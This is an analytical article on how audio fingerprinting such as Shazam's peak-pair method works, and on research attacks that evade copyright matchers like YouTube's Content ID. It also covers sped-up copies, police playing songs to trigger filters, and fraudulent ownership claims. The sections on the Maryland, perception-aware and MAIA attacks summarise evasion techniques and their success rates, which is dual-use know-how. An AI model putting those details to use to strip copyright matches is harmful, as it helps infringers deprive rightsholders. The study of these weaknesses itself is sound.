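Few companies publish their matching methods, but Shazam has. Avery Wang's *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (2003) explains how the service recognises a song from a few seconds of audio recorded by a phone in a noisy room.

The program first finds peaks in the spectrogram, which are points with more energy than all their neighbours in time and frequency. It keeps the strongest peaks in each area and records only their times and frequencies, not their loudness. Equalisation makes peaks louder or quieter but rarely moves them, while noise hides some peaks and adds others.

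A single peak is not distinctive, because many songs have one at, say, 900 hertz. The program pairs each peak with several that follow soon after it. Each pair produces a hash, a number that encodes the two frequencies and the time between them. If each of the three can take about 1,000 values, there are about a billion possible hashes. The library stores every hash with the name of its recording and the time when it occurs. Wang estimates that making ten pairs per peak takes ten times the storage but speeds up the search about 10,000 times.

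Unrelated songs share some hashes by chance, so the program also checks the timing. In a true copy, the gap between a hash's time in the library recording and its time in the upload should be the same for every matching hash. The score is the largest number of matching hashes with the same gap.

Suppose a library recording has four peaks:

- A: 400 hertz at 10.0 seconds
- B: 900 hertz at 10.5 seconds
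- C: 600 hertz at 11.0 seconds
- D: 1,200 hertz at 11.5 seconds

The program pairs each peak with the next two, which gives five hashes. Someone then uploads an excerpt that starts eight seconds into the recording.

| Hash | Time in upload | Time in library recording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B: 400 Hz, 900 Hz, 0.5 s apart | 2.0 s | 10.0 s | 8.0 s |
| A–C: 400 Hz, 600 Hz, 1.0 s apart | 2.0 s | 10.0 s | 8.0 s |
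| B–C: 900 Hz, 600 Hz, 0.5 s apart | 2.5 s | 10.5 s | 8.0 s |
| B–D: 900 Hz, 1,200 Hz, 1.0 s apart | 2.5 s | 10.5 s | 8.0 s |
| C–D: 600 Hz, 1,200 Hz, 0.5 s apart | 3.0 s | 11.0 s | 8.0 s |

All five hashes have the same gap of 8.0 seconds, so the score is 5. Another song might share two of the hashes, but with gaps of 31 and 54 seconds, so its score would be 1. If a match requires a score of at least 3, the program reports the first song and ignores the second.

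If peak B disappears, the program loses three of its five hashes, so the score falls to 2 and it misses the match. Losing a quarter of the peaks has destroyed 60% of the hashes. More generally, if each peak survives with probability p, a pair survives with probability of about p². Shazam can still find matches despite these losses because it makes so many pairs. According to Wang, a badly degraded 15-second sample can still produce a reliable match when only 1% to 2% of its hashes survive.

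Shazam's developers set the threshold by measuring how high wrong songs score, allowing for the size of the library, and choosing an acceptable false positive rate, such as 0.01%. In a test against 10,000 songs, Shazam still recognised about half of the 15-second samples when recorded pub noise had eight times the power of the music.

### Rebuilding the matcher as a neural network

An attacker can easily calculate how each small change to the waveform affects a neural network's score. Shazam's method might seem safer because it uses fixed, handwritten rules.

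Saadatpanah and colleagues showed that the same rules can be written as a small neural network. One layer computes the spectrogram, and another finds the peaks by comparing each point with the largest value around it. The network needs no training, and standard methods can calculate which changes to the waveform would remove or move the peaks. According to the University of Maryland's project web page, *Attacks on copyright systems*, the researchers chose Shazam's method partly because it was a harder target than an ordinary neural network. It was also one of the few published methods known to have been used commercially.

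Their simplest attack reduces the number of peaks that the altered song shares with the original. This worked very well against the researchers' own copy of the matcher, which counts a peak as shared only if it is at exactly the same point in the spectrogram. The attack can therefore succeed by moving each peak to a neighboring point, but this does not help against other systems.

In the four-peak example, suppose the copy measures frequency in steps of 10 hertz. Moving peak B from 900 to 910 hertz then destroys three hashes, just as deleting it would. But a system that measures in steps of 50 hertz would record both versions as 900, and all five hashes would still match. The attacker doesn't know what steps a closed service uses, so a change of one step on the copy is not a reliable attack.

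The researchers therefore required each peak to move well away from its original position. They also smoothed the altered audio before their copy analysed it, so that the attack could not depend on abrupt changes that another system might miss. Both measures made the copy harder to fool and required larger perturbations, but made the attack more likely to transfer to other systems. In a second version, they also pushed the song's peaks towards those of a different song, so that the added sound resembled a remix instead of noise.

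### What it took to fool each system

The table gives the size of the changes on a scale where every sample lies between 0 and 1. These figures would be twice as large on the −1 to 1 scale used for the speaker-recognition tests.

| Target | Kind of change | Largest change to any sample | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own copy, 90% of hashes removed | Adversarial, white-box | 0.012 | 0.004 |
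| Own copy, 95% removed | Adversarial, white-box | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| Own copy, 99% removed | Adversarial, white-box | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| AudioTag | Adversarial, transfer | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| AudioTag | Random noise | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Content ID | Adversarial, transfer | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Content ID | Random noise | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The paper presents the last column as a measure of total size, but the figures are too small for that, so they are presumably averages (root mean square). On average, fooling AudioTag took changes more than three times as large as fooling the researchers' own copy at 99%, even though the largest change was smaller. The largest change alone is misleading because the white-box attack needed large changes at only a few moments.

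The white-box rows also give the percentage of hashes removed, not the percentage of songs missed. A system like Shazam's might still recognise a song with 5% or 10% of its hashes left. But the researchers' network outputs single peaks, not pairs. If their percentages refer to peaks, removing 90% would leave only about 1% of the pairs, near the limit of what Shazam can use.

AudioTag advertised that it could cope with noise, distortion and changes of speed. The adversarial changes that fooled it were "not easily noticeable by humans". Saadatpanah and colleagues suspect that AudioTag's design resembles their copy. Fooling Content ID took roughly three times as much alteration. These changes were quite noticeable, but people could still recognise the songs immediately.

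Random noise had to be four times as large as the adversarial changes to fool AudioTag, and about three times as large to fool Content ID. Measured by typical change, the ratios are 3 and 2.7. In the weighted-sum example at the start, an attacker who knew the weights moved the score about 400 times as far as random noise of the same size. The Maryland researchers could not examine the systems they attacked, and their attack was only moderately more efficient than random noise.

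### How strong is the evidence?

The 2019 preprint used 30-second clips from two songs, Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok". The version presented at a machine-learning conference in 2020 used top Billboard songs from the previous ten years, though Saadatpanah and colleagues don't state how many. The perturbation sizes are the same in both versions, but the later one adds success rates. The attack evaded AudioTag for 90% of songs and Content ID for 67%, so Content ID still recognised a third of the songs despite audible damage.

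The later test also used 30-second clips, and a full song gives a matcher more chances to detect a match. A song of three and a half minutes contains seven clips. If each clip independently had a 67% chance of evading detection, all seven would evade it only 6% of the time. Results for clips from the same song are probably correlated, so the real figure would be higher, but it could still be well below 67%.

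The results also come from a single period, and both services can change without notice. Saadatpanah and colleagues notified the affected companies before publishing. In a 2022 study, other researchers reran the Maryland attack on YouTube for comparison, and it still worked on some clips. Neither study shows how today's Content ID would respond.

The Maryland researchers were not audio experts and called their methods "far from optimal". They expected specialists to find changes that were harder to hear. They also thought commercial systems probably used trained neural networks, so their copy of Shazam may have been a poor substitute for Content ID. With a better substitute, they might have needed smaller changes to the audio.

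### Are copyright matchers unusually exposed?

Saadatpanah and colleagues argue that copyright matching is more vulnerable than most uses of machine learning, partly because uploaders send files straight to the server. Their argument is convincing, although it applies equally to AI-music detection. Shazam's designers wanted a method that could cope with pub noise and phone compression, but an attacker who controls every sample can target the spectrogram peaks.

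They also argue that most uploads contain nothing protected, so a matcher has to be cautious. Most home videos are protected by copyright too, but the argument still holds because they are not in the reference library. The size of the library strengthens this argument. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, say that a service with millions of items needs a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons or lower. Even at that rate, a platform that compared each upload with a million recordings would wrongly match almost one innocent upload in ten.

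But a matcher can have a cautious threshold without being fragile. Unrelated recordings share so few correctly timed hashes that Shazam can require strong evidence of a match and still recognize a recording that has lost nearly all its hashes. Content ID's tolerance of loud random noise suggests that it also has much more evidence than it needs.

The argument from similarity is weaker. Saadatpanah and colleagues note that image classifiers are easy to fool when they must distinguish many similar categories, such as dog breeds, and suggest that copyright matchers have the same difficulty with similar recordings. A small change to a picture can make a classifier mistake one breed for a similar one, but an uploader who wants to avoid a match only needs the song to stop resembling its own entry in the library. Wang also reports that Shazam can pick out the right version of a song from several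 performances that people can hardly tell apart. Similar recordings could still force a platform to set a higher threshold, and they could matter more to someone trying to cause a false match.

The researchers did not directly test any of the three arguments. They did not play their altered songs through a speaker, vary a matcher's threshold, or compare libraries that had many similar songs with libraries that had fewer.

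### An attack designed around listeners

The Maryland attack limited the largest change to any sample, but that measure has little to do with how a song sounds, as with changes of speed. In *Perception-Aware Attack*, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022) set out to measure which changes people notice and to design an attack around that.

Duan and colleagues asked 35 student volunteers to compare 60 pairs of original and altered five-second clips, and to rate the difference from 0 (imperceptible) to 5 (very noisy). The largest change to any sample barely correlated with these ratings (0.09). They then trained a model to predict the ratings from changes in pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings and were typically off by 0.4 points, but the typical error rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 points on new clips.

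The Maryland attack adds quiet instrumental parts that play notes already in the song. This changes the timbre, and with it the pattern of peaks, while leaving the tune and rhythm largely intact. The researchers had no inside knowledge of Content ID, so they built a substitute from Shazam's published method and set its threshold using YouTube's results for some test clips. The attack therefore relied on queries as well as transfer.

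They tested the attack on the live service by uploading clips to a private YouTube channel. For each method, they made 240 clips of 30 seconds each, all of which had already fooled the substitute. The table shows the predicted listener ratings at two success rates against YouTube.

| Attack | Rating at 20% success | Rating at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues' attack | 1.6 | 2.5 |
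| Maryland attack, with noise shifted to where the music masks it | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Maryland attack | 2.7 | nearly 4 |

On the volunteers' scale, a rating between 2 and 3 meant a slight but noticeable difference, and one between 3 and 4 meant noticeable and noisy. By these ratings, the new attack sounded better at 80% success than the Maryland attack did at 20%. But the ratings come from the model, which Duan and colleagues had also used to choose the quietest-sounding version of each clip, so they will tend to favour the new attack.

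Listeners' ratings support the same ranking. Two groups totalling 29 people compared original clips with versions altered just enough to get past YouTube. For classical music, the groups gave the new attack average ratings of 0.7 and 1.6, and the Maryland attack 3.2 and 2.9. Rock was harder to alter discreetly, with ratings of 2.0 and 2.6 for the new attack. Only the first group had taken part in the original rating study, so the second group's ratings, which were less favourable to the new attack, are probably the better guide.

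People who come across an upload rarely have the original to compare it with. Duan and colleagues played listeners altered clips of unfamiliar songs without the originals. One group did not clearly notice anything wrong 81% of the time, and the other 70% of the time. The researchers do not mention playing unaltered clips in this test, so it is unclear how often the same listeners would have found ordinary music odd. All the listeners were students, and none were music experts.

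Duan and colleagues reported the weakness to Google, which first classified it as an abuse risk. Google pointed out that YouTube removes protected content when the owner asks, and eventually decided not to treat it as a security bug. Owners can still find an altered song by listening, so the reply makes some sense, but they rely on automatic matching because they cannot listen to every upload.

### MAIA and cover songs

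*MAIA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces parts of a song instead of adding sound to all of it. The attack identifies the passages that most influence a classifier's output, then uses a generative model to create new audio for them. The new audio has to fit the surrounding music and mislead the classifier.

The researchers tested MAIA on two research models, one that recognises cover versions and one that sorts music by genre. In a listening test with 100 participants, a rating of 5 meant no perceivable difference, so higher ratings favour the attacker.

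| Target | Attacker's knowledge | Success rate | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover-song model | White-box | 92.8% | 4.0 |
| Cover-song model | Black-box | 80.1% | 3.6 |
| Genre model | White-box | 93.5% | 3.8 |
| Genre model | Black-box | 77.9% | 3.3 |

Older attacks on the same models succeeded less often and sounded worse, with ratings between 2.5 and 3.4.

The researchers did not test any live service or audio fingerprinting system. A cover-song model has to recognise a composition in a new performance, while a fingerprint identifies one particular recording. Wang did not expect Shazam's method to recognise even a live version by the same artist. MAIA's success against cover-song models is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against fingerprinting.

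MAIA might be a poor way to evade a fingerprint because it leaves much of the song untouched, and Shazam's method can identify a recording from a few intact seconds. The black-box version also needs up to 1,000 queries per song, and it works best when the target returns a confidence score, not just a match or no match.

### Making fingerprints more robust

Newer matching systems train a neural network to produce the fingerprint. The network learns to give a piece of music and an edited copy of it similar embeddings, and to keep the embeddings of different songs apart. In *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (2025), Singh, Bhat and colleagues took large networks already trained on music and trained them further on music altered with noise, filters, compression and changes of tempo and pitch.

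They made ten-second queries from 1,000 songs in a library of 5,000. The table shows how often the best match was the right song, for their best network, MuQ, and for Dejavu, an open-source program similar to Shazam.

| Change to the query | Dejavu | MuQ |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo | 25% | 96% |
| Pitch | 91% | 94% |
| Tempo and pitch | 12% | 87% |
| Background noise | 71% | 97% |
| Low frequencies only | 87% | 74% |
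| Middle frequencies only | 9% | 63% |
| Encodec compression | 3% | 96% |
| Average of all eleven changes | 49% | 88% |

MuQ had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on the same kinds of changes they used in the test. Every query also came from a song in the library, so MuQ could always return its best guess. This suits a music-recognition app, but a copyright matcher also has to return no match for most uploads, and the test did not measure how often MuQ would wrongly match a song outside the library. In a second test, MuQ's F1 for finding the right recordings fell from 95.5% to 87.3% when the library grew from 99 files to 953, and upload platforms have millions of files.

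Singh and colleagues did not test optimised attacks, and they leave deliberate evasion to future work. Saadatpanah and colleagues had warned that training on common distortions would not protect a network against adversarial examples. A neural fingerprint also gives a white-box attacker a simpler target than hand-written rules do. The Maryland researchers recommend adversarial training but did not try it. Duan and colleagues doubt that the usual version would stop their attack, because it prepares a network for small changes to each sample, whereas their attack makes larger changes that sound natural. They suggest adding pitch and rhythm to the fingerprint, which would take much more computation.

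Kazempourradi and colleagues compared openly available fingerprints and included a white-box attack optimised against CLAP, a neural network that represents the general character of a sound. The attack did not work on Chromaprint, which uses hand-designed features, and it barely affected audfprint, which matches pairs of peaks much as Shazam does. A platform that ran both a neural and a hand-designed fingerprint might therefore catch some songs optimised against only one of them.

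In the same comparison, a small pitch shift was enough to evade the other fingerprints without any optimisation. This is hard to reconcile with Dejavu's 91% on pitch-shifted queries, since audfprint and Dejavu both rely on peaks and a pitch shift moves every peak. The two groups may have shifted the pitch in different ways. Kazempourradi and colleagues also required each match to exceed a threshold, while Singh and colleagues accepted the best guess.

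## Sped-up songs and forced matches on upload platforms

The Maryland researchers computed their changes to each song, but people outside the laboratory seem to use simpler methods. In a lawsuit that ended in April 2026, Universal Music accused a distributor of releasing sped-up copies of hits under misspelled artist names. Two fraudsters took in about $23 million by claiming other people's songs on YouTube. In 2021, police officers in California played pop songs while being filmed, apparently to trigger copyright matches.

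### From a match to a dispute

Content ID compares every upload with reference files that rightsholders supply. To get access, rightsholders must show YouTube that they need a large-scale tool, understand copyright and have the staff to manage automatic matching. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which summarises YouTube's latest transparency report, 7,626 rightsholders had access in 2025 and 4,454 used it. Those who used it made over 99% of all copyright claims on the site, an average of about 560,000 each. Small labels and independent musicians can use Content ID through a distributor, usually for a fee or a share of the revenue.

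Each rightsholder decides in advance whether to block a matching video, take its advertising revenue or just track its audience. Rightsholders chose the revenue for over 90% of claims in 2025, and YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion by December 2024. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that a claim usually affects only the video, not the channel. YouTube blocks any one-to-three-minute Short with an active claim, whatever the rightsholder chose. *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026) reports that uploaders outside the European Economic Area can now clear a claim by swapping the song for an AI-generated instrumental.

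An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can dispute it. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), describes the first three stages below. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes the fourth.

1. The uploader disputes the claim. It expires if the claimant does not respond within 30 days.
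2. If the claimant upholds it, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant has seven days to respond.
3. A claimant who rejects the appeal must file a legal removal request. If YouTube accepts it, the video comes down and the channel gets a copyright strike.
4. The uploader can send a counter-notification. If YouTube accepts that, the video returns unless the claimant shows within ten US business days that they have taken legal action.

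YouTube holds the advertising revenue during a dispute and pays it to whoever wins. But the claimant decides the first two stages of the dispute, so an uploader can go through both without a neutral party reviewing the video.

| Content ID in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Disputed by the uploader | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes the uploader won | about 8.7 million (67.42%) |
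| Claims that reached the last stage | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | fewer than 107 |

The successful disputes amount to 0.35% of all claims, but this is not Content ID's error rate. An uploader also wins when the claimant doesn't reply. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 claims in which 21 disputes ended that way, so some valid claims may lapse. On the other hand, many people may not bother to dispute a wrong claim, especially if their video stays up and earns little.

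### What Content ID misses

A better way to measure errors is to upload music whose copyright status is already known. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, did this with several thousand private videos. Content ID missed 45% of the videos it should have flagged and flagged 45% of those it should not have.

According to the later draft, the misses were among 4,000 thirty-second excerpts of commercial recordings, and the false alarms were among 790 freely licensed recordings of old classical works. The false-alarm figure therefore does not mean that Content ID claims nearly half of all innocent uploads.

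Most of the misses probably had little to do with the matching technology. When Content ID flagged a commercial recording, it identified the right work 97.9% of the time. It flagged about 90% of recordings from the three major labels but only a little over half of those from other labels, and many of those labels may never have supplied a reference. The audit used unaltered excerpts, so it does not measure how many sped-up copies get through.

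### Universal's suit against Believe

The best-known allegations about altered copies come from a lawsuit that Universal and two other music companies filed in November 2024 against Believe, a French music company, and its distribution service TuneCore, seeking at least $500 million. Distributors deliver recordings to Spotify, YouTube, TikTok and other services for musicians and labels.

According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Believe settle lawsuit that alleged ‘industrial-scale’ copyright infringement*, the complaint focused on sped-up or remixed copies. Many carried misspelled artist names such as "Kendrik Laamar" and "Jutin Biber". *$500 Million Copyright Clash*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, adds that the changes allegedly made it easier to evade detection on social media. Misspelling a name doesn't change a track's audio fingerprint, but it might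 get the track past a check of artist names.

Universal and the other plaintiffs also alleged that Believe had used Content ID to claim recordings it did not own. They said it kept distributing some of these tracks on other services even after losing ownership disputes on YouTube.

Believe said it "strongly refute[d]" the claims. The two sides paused the case for settlement talks in December 2025, and on 3 April 2026 they filed an agreement to dismiss all the claims for good. They did not disclose the financial terms of the settlement, and no court decided whether Believe had done what Universal alleged.

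In October 2024, TikTok ended licensing talks with Merlin, which represents independent labels, citing large volumes of sped-up and altered recordings from some Merlin members. In the week of the Believe settlement, TikTok's distribution service, SoundOn, announced that it would use ACRCloud's matching technology to catch altered tracks before delivering them. Universal and TikTok both had commercial reasons to stress the problem, and examples from a lawsuit or a licensing dispute do not show what share of uploads is altered.

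Many people who speed up songs, such as fans who make nightcore versions, are not trying to evade anything. The owner of the recording may still want a match. A fan may not mind if the label takes the advertising revenue after a match, but someone who releases the track under a false name probably wants the royalties.

### Police officers who played pop songs

On 5 February 2021, the activist Sennett Devermont went to the Beverly Hills police headquarters to request body-camera footage and streamed the visit live on Instagram. Sergeant William Fair asked how many people were watching, then took out his phone and played Sublime's "Santeria", according to the Beverly Hills Courier's *BHPD Officers Tactics Under Review* (2021). Engadget's *LA cops tried using Instagram's copyright filter* reports at least three such videos of Beverly Hills officers.

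Reporters inferred that the officers wanted Instagram's copyright filter to act against Devermont. Vice's *Is This Beverly Hills Cop Playing Sublime’s ‘Santeria’ to Avoid Being Live-Streamed?* (2021) raised this motive as a question. The Next Web's *Beverly Hills cops try to weaponize Instagram’s algorithms* (2021) called the attempt a failure. The police department opened a review.

In the summer of 2021, a sheriff's sergeant in Alameda County, California, played Taylor Swift's "Blank Space" to keep protesters from posting their recording of him to YouTube. He was arguing with them about their banners outside an Oakland courthouse. KTVU's *Alameda County sheriff sergeant being investigated after he played Taylor Swift* quotes him telling them they could record, but "I just know it can't be posted to YouTube".

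The protesters posted it there anyway. Engadget's *Cop tried to use a Taylor Swift song* (2021) reported 300,000 views on YouTube and almost 800,000 on Twitter. The sheriff's office investigated the sergeant, and Police1 reports that a spokesman condemned the practice.

Even if Content ID had matched the song, the video would probably have stayed up, because most music owners would rather collect the advertising revenue than block the video. Live streams are more vulnerable, since Instagram's filters can shut them down over background music, as KTVU notes, and a later appeal cannot bring back the audience.

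A stricter threshold would do little to prevent this tactic, because the match is correct when a song is clearly audible in a video. A platform would instead need a rule about how to respond to a match, such as leaving a stream running when the music is brief and in the background.

### False ownership claims

In a false ownership claim, the matcher also works correctly, but the reference file is fraudulent. Someone registers a recording that belongs to another person, and Content ID then finds it in other people's videos and sends the revenue to the fraudster.

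The largest known case involved a company called MediaMuv. Its two founders falsely claimed more than 50,000 songs and received about $23.4 million, according to *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023). One was sentenced to 70 months in prison. The other was sentenced to 46 months, according to TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*, which adds that MediaMuv had no direct access to Content ID and went through a trusted third party.

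Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, also faced copyright claims made through an intermediary. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) reports that someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos through the distributor Vydia and used them to claim several of Campbell's videos. YouTube told Campbell that she was now sharing revenue with the music's "copyright owners", although the songs were in the public domain. Vydia released the claims and banned the user.

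Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, suspected that the user had noticed Campbell's recordings were missing from the matching databases and registered them first. He said only 0.02% of Vydia's more than six million claims had proved invalid. That is about 1,200 claims, not counting invalid ones that the victims never noticed or contested.

A fraudster can also skip Content ID and send YouTube a removal request, which anyone can do through a web form. According to Novaknown, which draws on reporting by 404 Media, a company called Media Nov Records did this in October 2026 to claim the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a traditional Bulgarian song. YouTube took down the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her counter-notifications. Media Nov withdrew the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter.

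Shokin's case shows a weakness in the last stage of the appeal process. Because YouTube rejected her counter-notifications, Media Nov never faced the ten-day deadline to take legal action. Shokin could not reach a person at either company.

### Checks on claimants and uploaders

YouTube limits access to Content ID because a single inaccurate reference file can cause thousands of automatic claims, a figure reported in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. A YouTube team checks references for material that is in the public domain or that the claimant does not exclusively own. YouTube also re-evaluates its partners and can withdraw their access.

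YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the removal requests sent through the web form in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for YouTube's other removal tools. This suggests that fewer restrictions might lead to more false claims. But MediaMuv and the user who targeted Campbell both gained access through approved companies, so the restrictions work only if those companies check their own customers.

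Repeat-infringer rules are meant to deter uploaders. US law protects a platform from damages for its users' infringements only if, among other conditions, it has a policy for dealing with repeat infringers. YouTube issues strikes for removal requests but normally not for Content ID claims, so an uploader whose sped-up songs keep matching may lose the revenue each time without putting the channel at risk. A false removal request can also give an innocent musician a strike, as it did to Shokin.

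### Matching at other speeds

The peak-pair method that Shazam published has trouble with sped-up songs because a change of speed alters all three numbers in every hash. In the earlier example, peaks A and B were at 400 and 900 hertz, half a second apart. At 25% higher speed, they are at 500 and 1,125 hertz, 0.4 seconds apart. Two quantities stay the same:

- the ratio of the frequencies: 900 ÷ 400 = 1,125 ÷ 500 = 2.25
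- the first frequency times the interval: 400 × 0.5 = 500 × 0.4 = 200

A matcher that stores these two values can recognise the pair at any speed. It also has to change its timing check, because the gap between a hash's time in the library recording and its time in the upload now grows steadily through the song.

The drawback is that a hash of two numbers distinguishes fewer pairs than a hash of three. If each number can take about 1,000 values, the number of possible hashes falls from a billion to a million, and unrelated songs will share hashes by chance about 1,000 times as often. Software can also change pitch and tempo separately. Only the frequency ratio stays the same under every combination of the two changes, and using it alone leaves about 1,000 possible hashes.

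The platform can instead keep the original hashes and search for each upload at many speeds, but this multiplies the comparisons. In the earlier example, a platform with a million recordings made about one false match for every ten innocent uploads. Searching at 20 speeds would raise the rate to about two false matches per upload, unless the platform also set a stricter threshold.

Melody matching tolerates larger differences. Arnórsson and colleagues explain that Content ID first looks for a matching recording and, if it finds none, compares the melody with known compositions. This lets a songwriter's publisher claim a cover version. It might also catch a heavily altered copy, but a melody match identifies only the composition, so the label that owns the recording could still get no match.

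### The cost of a looser match

The audit's classical recordings show how similar music can cause false claims. Content ID made 417 claims on these videos and identified the right composition in 92.6% of them, but never the right recording. For example, it might match a 1960s performance of a Bach suite to another artist's 2010 recording. This result is hard to reconcile with LaManna's statement, in defence of Vydia, that a claim "requires an exact match".

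Incorrect rights data also contributed, and better matching would not correct it. One claimant accounted for nearly a fifth of the 417 claims, and the data behind some claims credited a piece by Haydn, who died in 1809, to Bartók, who died in 1945.

The table shows how loosening the threshold would affect a hypothetical platform that receives 5,000 altered copies and a million legitimate uploads a day.

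| Threshold | Altered copies caught | Innocent uploads flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2,000 (40%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| Medium | 3,500 (70%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Loose | 4,500 (90%) | 10,000 (1%) |

Moving from strict to medium catches 1,500 more copies and flags 900 more innocent uploads. The next step catches another 1,000 copies but flags another 9,000 innocent uploads. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the platform does with a match, because having a person check 9,000 uploads does much less harm than blocking them.

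### What rightsholders and users want

Large rightsholders earn money from matches, so they have good reason to want matching to cover altered copies. Universal also wants others to stop such copies earlier. Its 2024 licensing deal with TikTok included commitments to protect its artists from manipulated music, and its suit targeted the distributor rather than individual uploaders. YouTube presents Content ID as a success for the industry. Diab (2026) writes in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that something the music business had feared became a source of income.

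Smaller rightsholders have a different complaint because they often lack direct access to the matching system. A more tolerant matcher would not help them if it had no reference for their music.

EFF, a US digital-rights group, argues that copyright filters block legal uses. A matcher can detect a song in a video but cannot determine whether the use is legal, as it may be in a review. EFF also rejects YouTube's view that few disputes mean few problems. In its response to the 2021 figures, EFF says that users have neither the time nor the money to lobby for improvements, and that leaving YouTube is not realistic.

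Arnórsson and colleagues suggest letting more rightsholders use the matcher to find copies of their work, but requiring them to pass stricter checks before they can block a video or take its revenue. This would help musicians like Campbell find copies of their recordings without giving every new claimant the power that MediaMuv abused. The system would cost more to run, and someone would still have to decide whose claim to believe.
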